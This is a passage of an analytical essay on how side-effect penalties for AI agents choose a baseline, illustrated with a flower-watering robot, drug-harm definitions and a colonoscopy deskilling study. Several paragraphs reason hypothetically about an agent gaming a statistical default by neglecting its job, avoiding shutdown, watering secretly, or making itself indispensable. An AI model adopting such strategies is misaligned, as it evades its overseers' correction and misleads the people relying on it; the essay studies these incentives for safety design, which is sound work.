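The victim's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies. The default action is not to poison the drink, and the default utility is 1.

| Definition | What happens in the comparison | Utility in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action, all effects included | The backup poisons the drink | 0 | No harm |
| Default action, effect on the backup excluded | The backup does nothing | 1 | Harm of 1 |
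| Open alternatives with a default utility | We hold the backup's inaction fixed | 1 | Strict harm |

The basic formula misses the harm for the same reason the but-for test misses the cause. The formula does capture the harm if we exclude the path through the backup's action, as Richens and colleagues do with other people's reactions to a robbery.

Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller adjust the result by choosing the paths, and they ask for a principled way to choose. *Counterfactual harm* replies that choosing the paths is part of specifying the question, as it is when researchers measure the effect of a medical treatment along particular paths. Two more examples support this reply. In one, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he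 dies painlessly. Both examples have the same equations. Bob's outcome is worth 2 if Alice and Eve both leave him alone, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if only Eve does. Yet most of us would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him.

Richens and colleagues get these verdicts by excluding the path through Eve in the first story and including it in the second. This is the problem of isomorphism again, and they solve it with a choice that the equations don't determine. Open alternatives also require such a choice. If the default is the best outcome, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that Alice harmed Bob, though not strictly, in both stories. To conclude that she didn't harm him in the second, we would have to lower the default utility for a captive whom nobody can save.

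### Which alternatives were available

We can also apply both definitions to the coffee example. Let the passenger's utility be 1 after a careful drive, 0.9 after a spill and 0 after a crash. With the no-op as the default action and all effects included, the careless driver does no harm, since the no-op leads to a crash and 0 is less than 0.9. With careful driving as the default action, the harm is 0.1.

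With open alternatives and a default utility of 1, the careless driver harms the passenger on either comparison. The harm is strict because careful driving was also available. If a no-op had been the only alternative, the harm would not be strict, because the passenger would have been in a crash.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which people disagree about whether a better alternative was available. An autonomous car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the system steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver. Bob is hurt, but less badly than if he had hit the other car.

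Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The manufacturer's model contains only two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. If we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide, doing nothing leaves Bob unhurt, so the system harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing would really have led to the collision, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have swerved round the other car if the system had alerted him. His model adds alerting him as a third action, and if he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

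The definition doesn't settle the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer, and Beckers and colleagues don't want it to. It shows that the two disagree about which actions were available. A no-op baseline would hide this disagreement because it leaves out the option of alerting Bob.

### Objections to a fixed default

A fixed default action can never count as harmful, because the definition compares it with itself. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the usual drug to a patient, who has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. The doctor harmed the patient by accident, but if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is 0.

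Richens and colleagues answer that the default needn't be the action the doctor ought to take. To find out whether the drug itself harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. If a doctor neglects a patient who should be treated under the guidelines, we should compare the neglect with the recommended treatment.

This answer seems right for judging a case afterwards, when we can ask both questions, but the designer of a penalty has to choose one comparison before the agent acts. A penalty that uses no treatment as the default doesn't count neglecting patients as harm, while one that uses standard treatment leaves out the harm that standard treatment does. The designer could apply both penalties, but would then have to decide how much each one counts.

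### Objections to open alternatives

Leaving the alternatives open can make a definition count too many actions as harmful. This happens with the two treatments if we assume that every treatment is an available alternative and that the default utility is that of being alive. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients. Of these, 80% aren't allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived if the doctor had used it, so treatment 1 counts as harming 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and 80% of those would have survived on treatment 1, so it also counts as harming 16%. The definition no longer distinguishes the treatment that kills people from the one that only fails to save them.

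Like the example, this calculation assumes that the allergy is unrelated to how patients respond to treatment 1. Richens and colleagues don't give these percentages, but they make the underlying objection. They allow that the best alternative may be the right comparison for a doctor who can tell in advance which treatment a patient needs. The usual medical comparison with no treatment seems fairer for a doctor who can't.

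They also describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier. It even counts as strict harm, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had actually tried to rescue him.

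In another objection, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But the definition then implies that Alice harmed Bob too, because she could have given him her clubs. An agent penalized for harm under this definition would have a reason to give Bob the clubs, and more generally to intervene whenever it could bring somebody closer to the default.

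Beckers and colleagues say most of their account would work with other definitions of actual cause, so we could add a normality ordering to it. That would clear Alice, since giving away her clubs is less typical than keeping them. It might not clear the officer, because rescuing the soldier was his duty and a riverbank without the first sharpshooter is, if anything, more normal than one with him. The ordering removes alternatives that nobody would expect of the agent, but it can leave some that would have failed in practice.

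Searching through the alternatives also takes computation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, but they expect the models people use for harm to be small enough to check every possibility. That may be true in a courtroom, but a penalty has to be computed at every step, and with 20 variables that could be held fixed, there are more than a million combinations to check for each alternative action.

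A fixed default can make the calculation much easier. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Dose is continuous, so nobody could check every alternative one at a time. They compared each dose with no drug and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and loses only 2% of the benefit.

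## Agents whose presence changes what is normal

We can compare a drug with no drug because going without it has much the same effect whatever the doctor prescribed last year. An agent that works among the same people for months has no such stable comparison. People may react to its presence, come to rely on what it does, or come to see its habits as normal. In each case the agent has changed the reference point for its own actions, often without doing anything wrong.

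### A robot that waters the flowers

In a hypothetical case, a woman is watering her flowers every week during a dry summer. In June, her neighbors get a robot that waters her flowers along with theirs. She finds the soil wet and stops watering. In July, the robot stops watering them too. She doesn't notice in time, and her flowers die.

Let R₁ be 1 if the robot waters in June, R₂ be 1 if it waters in July, N be 1 if the neighbour waters in July, and D be 1 if the flowers die. The equations are

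N = 1 − R₁,
D = (1 − R₂) × (1 − N).

Together they give D = R₁ × (1 − R₂). This has the same form as the equation for the homeowner's flowers, with the robot's own watering in June in place of the hot weather. The flowers would have lived if the robot had never watered them or if it had kept watering them, so starting and stopping both pass the but-for test.

To compare the baselines, suppose each step lasts a month and the deviation is 1 when the flowers are alive in only one of the two states. For rollouts, the flowers are worth 1 in each month they are alive, with a discount factor of 0.99.

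| Reference point | What happens to the flowers in the comparison | What the robot is penalized for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | They are alive, as in June | Their death, every month from July |
| Inaction since deployment | They live, because the neighbour goes on watering | Their death, every month from July |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | They are alive after June and dead after July, as in fact | Nothing |
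| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | After a no-op in June, they live | Watering in June |
| Expected conduct | They live, because by July people expect the robot to water | Stopping in July |

With rollouts, the robot incurs the whole stepwise penalty when it waters. If it waters in June and then does nothing, the flowers survive one more month, and the rollout is worth 0.01. If it does nothing in June, the neighbour keeps watering, and the rollout is worth 1. So the robot incurs a penalty of 0.99β for watering in June, even though the flowers did well that month. When it stops in July, its action is the no-op, so it incurs no further penalty.

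Under the baseline of inaction since deployment, the death of the flowers counts as an effect of the robot, because they would have lived without it. In the conveyor belt example, putting the vase back on the belt did not count as an effect under the same baseline, because the vase would have broken anyway.

For the causal verdicts, we assume as before that variables typically take the values their equations give them. The neighbour's response then doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on what is typical for the robot. The witness for starting is a summer in which the robot never waters, and the witness for stopping is one in which it waters throughout.

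| Default | Typical conduct for the robot | Is starting a cause? | Is stopping a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the robot's first watering | Not watering | Yes | No |
| State at the end of June | Watering | No | Yes |
| Undisturbed course of a garden without robots | Not watering | Yes | No |
| Absence of action | Not watering | Yes | No |
| What this robot usually does, judged in July | Watering | No | Yes |
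| A promise to water all summer | Watering | No | Yes |
| Proper functioning of a robot built to carry boxes | Not watering | Yes | No |
| Freedom to start, but a duty to continue | Either in June, and watering in July if it watered in June | Yes | Yes |

In every row but the last, both verdicts follow from whether we judge watering or not watering to be normal for the robot. If not watering is normal, the flowers died because the robot started watering, and if watering is normal, they died because it stopped. What the robot did in June may have changed which of the two is normal by July.

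The last row is probably closest to what most people think. Its default depends on the circumstances, as the dam's did after heavy rain, but here the robot created those circumstances. Watering the flowers all summer and leaving them alone are both normal. Taking over the job and then stopping without telling anyone is less normal than either, so each alternative provides an admissible witness.

### Never switched on, or idle

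The inaction baseline usually describes a robot that is present and running but takes only no-ops. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) instead compares the world in which the AI is active with one in which nobody successfully turns it on. To make the second world possible, Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI has a low impact if the world given that the signal gets through is not too different from the world given that it is blocked.

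Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that this differs slightly from the inaction baseline of later work, because "the mere presence of the agent can influence the environment". They describe the comparison as being with an agent that was never deployed. But a machine that fails to start is still in the garden, so there are three comparisons to distinguish.

Suppose the neighbour stops watering as soon as she sees the delivery van, because she has heard that these robots look after the whole street. The robot then does nothing all summer, and the flowers die.

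| Comparison | What the neighbour does | Does the robot incur a penalty for the dead flowers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delivers a robot | She waters | Yes |
| A robot arrives but never starts | She waters only if she finds out that it isn't working | Only if she finds out |
| A robot arrives, starts and stays idle | She stops | No |

Marklund and colleagues can represent this difference because they use a separate table for a world where nobody deploys the agent. The neighbour keeps watering in that table but stops in the table for the idle robot.

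It isn't obvious that the robot should incur a penalty here. The delivery was somebody else's decision, and we might hold the owner responsible for failing to tell the neighbour what the robot was for. However, a designer who wants to know whether the street is better off with the robot has to take the flowers into account. If the penalty is based on a comparison with no delivery, the robot has a reason to water them or warn the neighbour, which seems helpful. But it also has a reason to reverse every other reaction to its arrival. If children come to the fence to look at it, for example, it has a reason to drive them away.

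Armstrong and Levinstein want any visible impact to come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence, so they suggest confining it to a sealed box, mainly so that people can't tell whether it is active. The neighbour would then behave the same way in both worlds until the AI did something. This might suit an AI that only analyses data, but it can't work for a robot that has to cross the lawn with a watering can.

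They also exclude from the comparison any variable too closely connected with whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption. The designer of the flower robot could likewise exclude the presence of a robot next door. But excluding whether the neighbour waters would remove part of the harm, and including it would make the penalty count the effect of the delivery again.

People's reactions also complicate the world in which the AI fails to start. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the surprised designers would probably just try again. If the owner restarts the robot after lunch, the comparison world also contains a working robot, and the neighbour gives up watering in both worlds, so the harm disappears from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to other methods for making the AI ignore such attempts but do not give the details. Those methods would have to describe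 how people behave when they believe the machine has failed for good, which nobody would normally observe.

### Coming to rely on it

According to Turner and colleagues, each of the three baselines implies a different assumption about what keeps the environment in good order. This helps explain the results for the garden, which the neighbour kept in order before the robot came. A starting-state baseline preserves what she had achieved by June, and a baseline of inaction since deployment assumes that she would have continued. Turner and colleagues intend the stepwise baseline to allow for people's responses to the agent.

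The neighbour did respond sensibly, since the soil was wet every week and watering it would have wasted her time. But her response made sense only while the robot was working, and she had no plan for July. Once she has adapted, the stepwise baseline treats the new arrangement as the background to the robot's next decision, however fragile that arrangement is.

This affects what the robot has reason to do once she relies on it. It could stop without notice, keep watering, or tell her to take over again. If it tells her, we assume she takes over at once. The table gives the total penalty by the end of July.

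| Robot's conduct in July | Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | Stepwise with rollouts, every difference | Inaction since deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without notice | 0.99β | 0.99β | β |
| Keeps watering | 0.99β | 1.00β | 0 |
| Tells the neighbour to take over | 0.99β | 1.99β | 0 |

If the stepwise penalty counts only losses, the robot has no reason to prefer any of the three. If it counts every difference, giving notice is the worst choice, because it saves flowers that would otherwise die. This is a slower version of the red-light problem. The inaction baseline does better, since keeping the flowers alive by either method incurs no penalty.

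However, the inaction baseline doesn't penalise the robot for making the neighbour dependent, provided the robot never stops. This matters if somebody wants to switch the robot off, because the flowers will die once the neighbour relies on it. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown, because they treat its design as a repeated process in which people correct its reward function when they see a mistake. If the penalty covers what happens after a shutdown, a robot that hasn't warned the neighbour has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the penalty doesn't cover this, the robot has no reason to prevent the flowers from dying after a shutdown.

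The same thing may have happened to doctors in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced AI tools for detecting polyps at the end of 2021, then used them for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tools arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

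In another 734 examinations, the doctors had the AI's help and found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is 2.9 percentage points higher than with the AI switched off for one examination, which is the stepwise comparison, and 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't establish that the AI helped or did harm. They do show that the sign of an estimated effect can depend on whether the baseline is doctors' performance before or after they got used to AI.

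Even the larger drop is uncertain evidence of lost skill. The study was observational, so something else that changed that winter, such as the mix of patients or the workload, could explain some of the difference. It also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, over a few months. We can't tell from the detection rates whether the doctors became worse at finding adenomas or just looked less carefully when the AI was off.

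If the drop is real, it is a more serious version of the neighbour's problem, because she can start watering again the day somebody tells her to, while a doctor may need months of practice to recover a skill.

### Becoming what is usual

An agent can also shift a default without anyone relying on it, by doing the same thing often enough. Livengood asks about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, which raises this possibility for people. Halpern and Hitchcock think we need both experiments and moral argument to find the right ordering for her case.

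Two defaults conflict here. She promised to water, so on a prescriptive default her failure to water has a normal witness and counts as a cause. But watering is unlike her, so on a statistical default based on her record, the witness is less normal than what happened, and her failure does not count as a cause. The homeowner's choice of her can then become the cause if people usually pick someone reliable. Halpern and Hitchcock tie her culpability to the promise but let her record affect the causal judgement.

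It matters whose record we use. In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose reported that the population's behaviour made no clear difference to people's causal ratings, but the individual's own habits did. People gave higher ratings to someone who was acting as he usually did, which is the opposite of what a statistical default predicts. If that carries over to the flowers, a reputation for negligence wouldn't lessen the neighbour's causal responsibility in most people's eyes, and might increase it.

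That would be reassuring about people's judgements, but a penalty with a statistical default would still use the rule that the neighbour hoped to exploit. Suppose a robot is supposed to water the flowers every week, and the penalty compares its conduct with whatever it did in most of the last ten weeks. If it skips the first six weeks, then by the end of the tenth its typical conduct is not to water, and it can neglect the flowers from then on without penalty. It is penalised while it builds up this record, so a patient agent may be more likely than an impatient one to find the strategy worthwhile.

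Using the population's record instead makes this much harder for a single robot, as it would for a single negligent neighbour. But robots of the same model may all run the same software. If a manufacturer sells a million that all skip the same weeks, the population's record reflects a single policy. The record of other models, or of people doing the same job, would be safer to use, at least until the robots have replaced them.

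An honest robot also changes what is statistically normal. After it has watered the flowers faultlessly for several summers, a week without watering is abnormal, and people will naturally say that the robot killed the flowers by stopping. We may want that verdict, but if a designer uses this norm as the default, a robot that stops helping is penalized more than a machine that never helped anyone. This gives the robot a reason not to start helping.

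### Testing the rules

A principled rule for setting the reference point should at least let us determine in advance whether the agent can shift it. No published test seems to compare the available rules on this point, so the answers below are inferences from the flower case and from how each rule works.

| Rule for fixing the reference point | Can the agent shift it? | What people have to supply |
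|---|---|---|
| Freeze it before deployment | No, but it goes out of date | A record of the starting state, or a forecast of the world without the agent |
| Use the undisturbed course | Yes, if people come to see the agent as part of the system | A boundary for the system and a model of what happens inside it |
| Use what is typical | Yes, by repetition | A choice of population and a record of its behaviour |
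| Use a duty or norm | Not the rule itself, but sometimes whether it applies | The rule, and a way to settle disputes about it |
| Use the purpose of the judgement | Yes, by changing which remedies are practical | The purpose, and knowledge of the remedies |
| Use expected conduct | Yes, by changing expectations | People's expectations, and whether "expect" means predict or require |
| Name a no-op by contract | Not the action, but what follows from it | A contract and forecasts of losses |
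| Delegate to a human | Not in the formal model, but perhaps in practice | A competent adviser |

Freezing the reference point is the most secure rule against manipulation, because no later action can change how the flowers looked when the robot arrived. But if the neighbour moves away in the third year and the new owner prefers gravel, a starting-state baseline gives the robot a reason to preserve the flowerbeds. A designer can avoid this by freezing only the comparison's starting point and predicting how the world would have developed from there without the robot. That prediction has to include the neighbour's move, the new owner's tastes and how much watering both would have done in a street with no robots.

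The prediction gets harder to check every year, because nobody observes that street. The Polish centres could compare doctors before and after exposure to AI only because they had records from before. If every hospital had already adopted the tools and kept no such records, the only known rate for examinations without AI would be the lower one. Marklund and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a designer may be unsure how an environment works. The designer may not know the facts, or may not yet have put in the time and effort to write them into a program. Both reasons apply here. The neighbour could probably describe what she would have done this July, but it would be much harder to describe everything that would have happened on the street over ten years.

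The undisturbed course avoids some of this if we agree that the robot is the disturbance. That is easy to agree on in June. After ten summers, the robot may be as much a part of the garden as the drains, and then the person who switches it off disturbs the system. Neither description is wrong, but they give different causes for the dead flowers. The boundary between the system and what disturbs it has moved because the robot has been useful for so long. To keep the original boundary, we have to go back to a frozen comparison.

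Expected conduct shifts even faster than typical conduct, because an announcement is enough to change what people predict. If a robot tells everyone on Monday that it won't water on Tuesday, the notice can help the neighbour make other arrangements, and we would like the robot's reference point to reflect that. But the same rule excuses a robot that announces it will drive over the flowerbeds. We want notice to count only in the first case, because the robot is free to stop watering but has no right to damage the flowers, and people's predictions don't capture that difference.

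If a norm sets the default, a negligent robot can't change it by repetition, because a promise, unlike a habit, doesn't lapse when somebody keeps breaking it. But the robot may still be able to affect whether the norm applies. Suppose its duty is to continue any job that people rely on. It could water the neighbour's flowers at irregular hours, so that she never feels sure enough to stop watering them herself. This may be what we want, since her flowers are then safe. But it could also water secretly at night, leaving her to think that the rain has been unusually good. She would then stop watering without knowing that she relied on anyone, so we have to define the duty in a way that settles whether it covers reliance people are unaware of.

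Norms also change over longer periods. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that people easily go from thinking something is common to thinking it is right. What a robot regularly does may therefore become the standard by which people judge it. A designer can fix the wording of a rule in advance but has less control over how people will interpret it in ten years.

On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, causal judgements help us choose what to correct. This works well in July, when the easiest reliable remedy is for the robot to give notice before it stops. Giving notice is therefore the sensible default, and the robot's failure to do so is the cause worth mentioning. Suppose instead that the neighbour has sold her hose and taken a job in another town. Notice would no longer be enough, and the most practical remedy might be to make the robot keep watering for good. The robot would have made its own watering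 the state we have reason to restore, because it made every other remedy harder. An agent could do this deliberately if it had a motive for becoming indispensable, or by accident while being helpful.

If a contract names the reference point, the choice doesn't depend on the agent's later interests. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* pairs each action that has side effects with a "safe default", the least committing action that keeps the same intent. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed change. The parties fix these pairings in advance, so the operator can't change the default after seeing the price, when it would naturally pick whichever made its action look cheapest.

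The price, or toll, is

toll = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default),

where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. If the action is less risky than the default, the operator pays nothing but gets no refund. Both losses assume that the agent follows a fixed continuation policy afterwards, and the toll is well defined only once the parties have agreed on this policy, the safe defaults, the risk measure, the boundary of the insurance and the set of admissible models.

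The toll for watering the flowers in June depends on the continuation policy. Suppose the flowers are worth 30, and the safe default for watering them is to offer to do it, after which the neighbour carries on watering them herself. If the continuation policy is to water all summer, the flowers survive either way and the toll is 0. If the policy is to do nothing after June, the toll is 30. Under the contract, the toll reflects the neighbour's dependence only if the parties foresee that the robot might stop.

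Stopping normally has no toll, because it is the same as doing nothing. But the contract can define the no-op differently. The parties could agree that once the robot has watered the garden for a month, the no-op is to keep watering. Stopping would then count as an action with side effects, provided the contract also lists the garden as covered. This is another form of the duty to continue, and it depends just as much on someone having thought to include it.

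The consequences of the action named in a contract can also change. For example, an assistant might answer a company's customers by email. In its first week, saving a draft instead of sending it is harmless, because the staff still read every message and will reply themselves. A year later, nobody opens the drafts folder. "Send" is still paired with "save draft", but an urgent complaint now goes unanswered if the assistant only saves a draft. If the assistant uses up its risk budget, the system may switch it to this default even though it is no longer safe.

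With delegation, the agent defers to a person instead of defaulting to a no-op. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can either act itself or let an adviser act, and the adviser's action affects the environment in the same way. The aim is to avoid traps, which are states that cause a permanent loss. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 every time, another makes all later rewards 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Experimenting would risk the trap, so the agent needs help from somebody who knows.

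The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser, or sometimes picks another action that passes this test. Kosoy proves that such an agent can do nearly as well as the best possible policy while delegating rarely. With everything else fixed, the bound on the number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so making the horizon sixteen times as long roughly doubles the bound.

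This method answers the objection that inaction may be unsafe, because the fallback on the motorway is a driver who can steer, though it isn't a side-effect penalty and doesn't measure distance from a baseline. In the garden, the robot's owner could make the decision in July. An owner who knows that the neighbour has stopped watering will keep the robot going or tell her, but otherwise the owner may simply cancel the job.

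The proof assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. This must hold in every state of the environment, including any state in which the adviser is out of practice. The agent can't shift the adviser's standards in the model, because the assumption excludes states in which the adviser's standards would slip.

Outside the model, as an agent delegates less often, its adviser has less to do. If the Polish results do reflect a loss of skill, the adviser's judgement may have declined by the time the agent next needs it. Regular practice without the AI might prevent that, but somebody would have to arrange it before the skill was lost.
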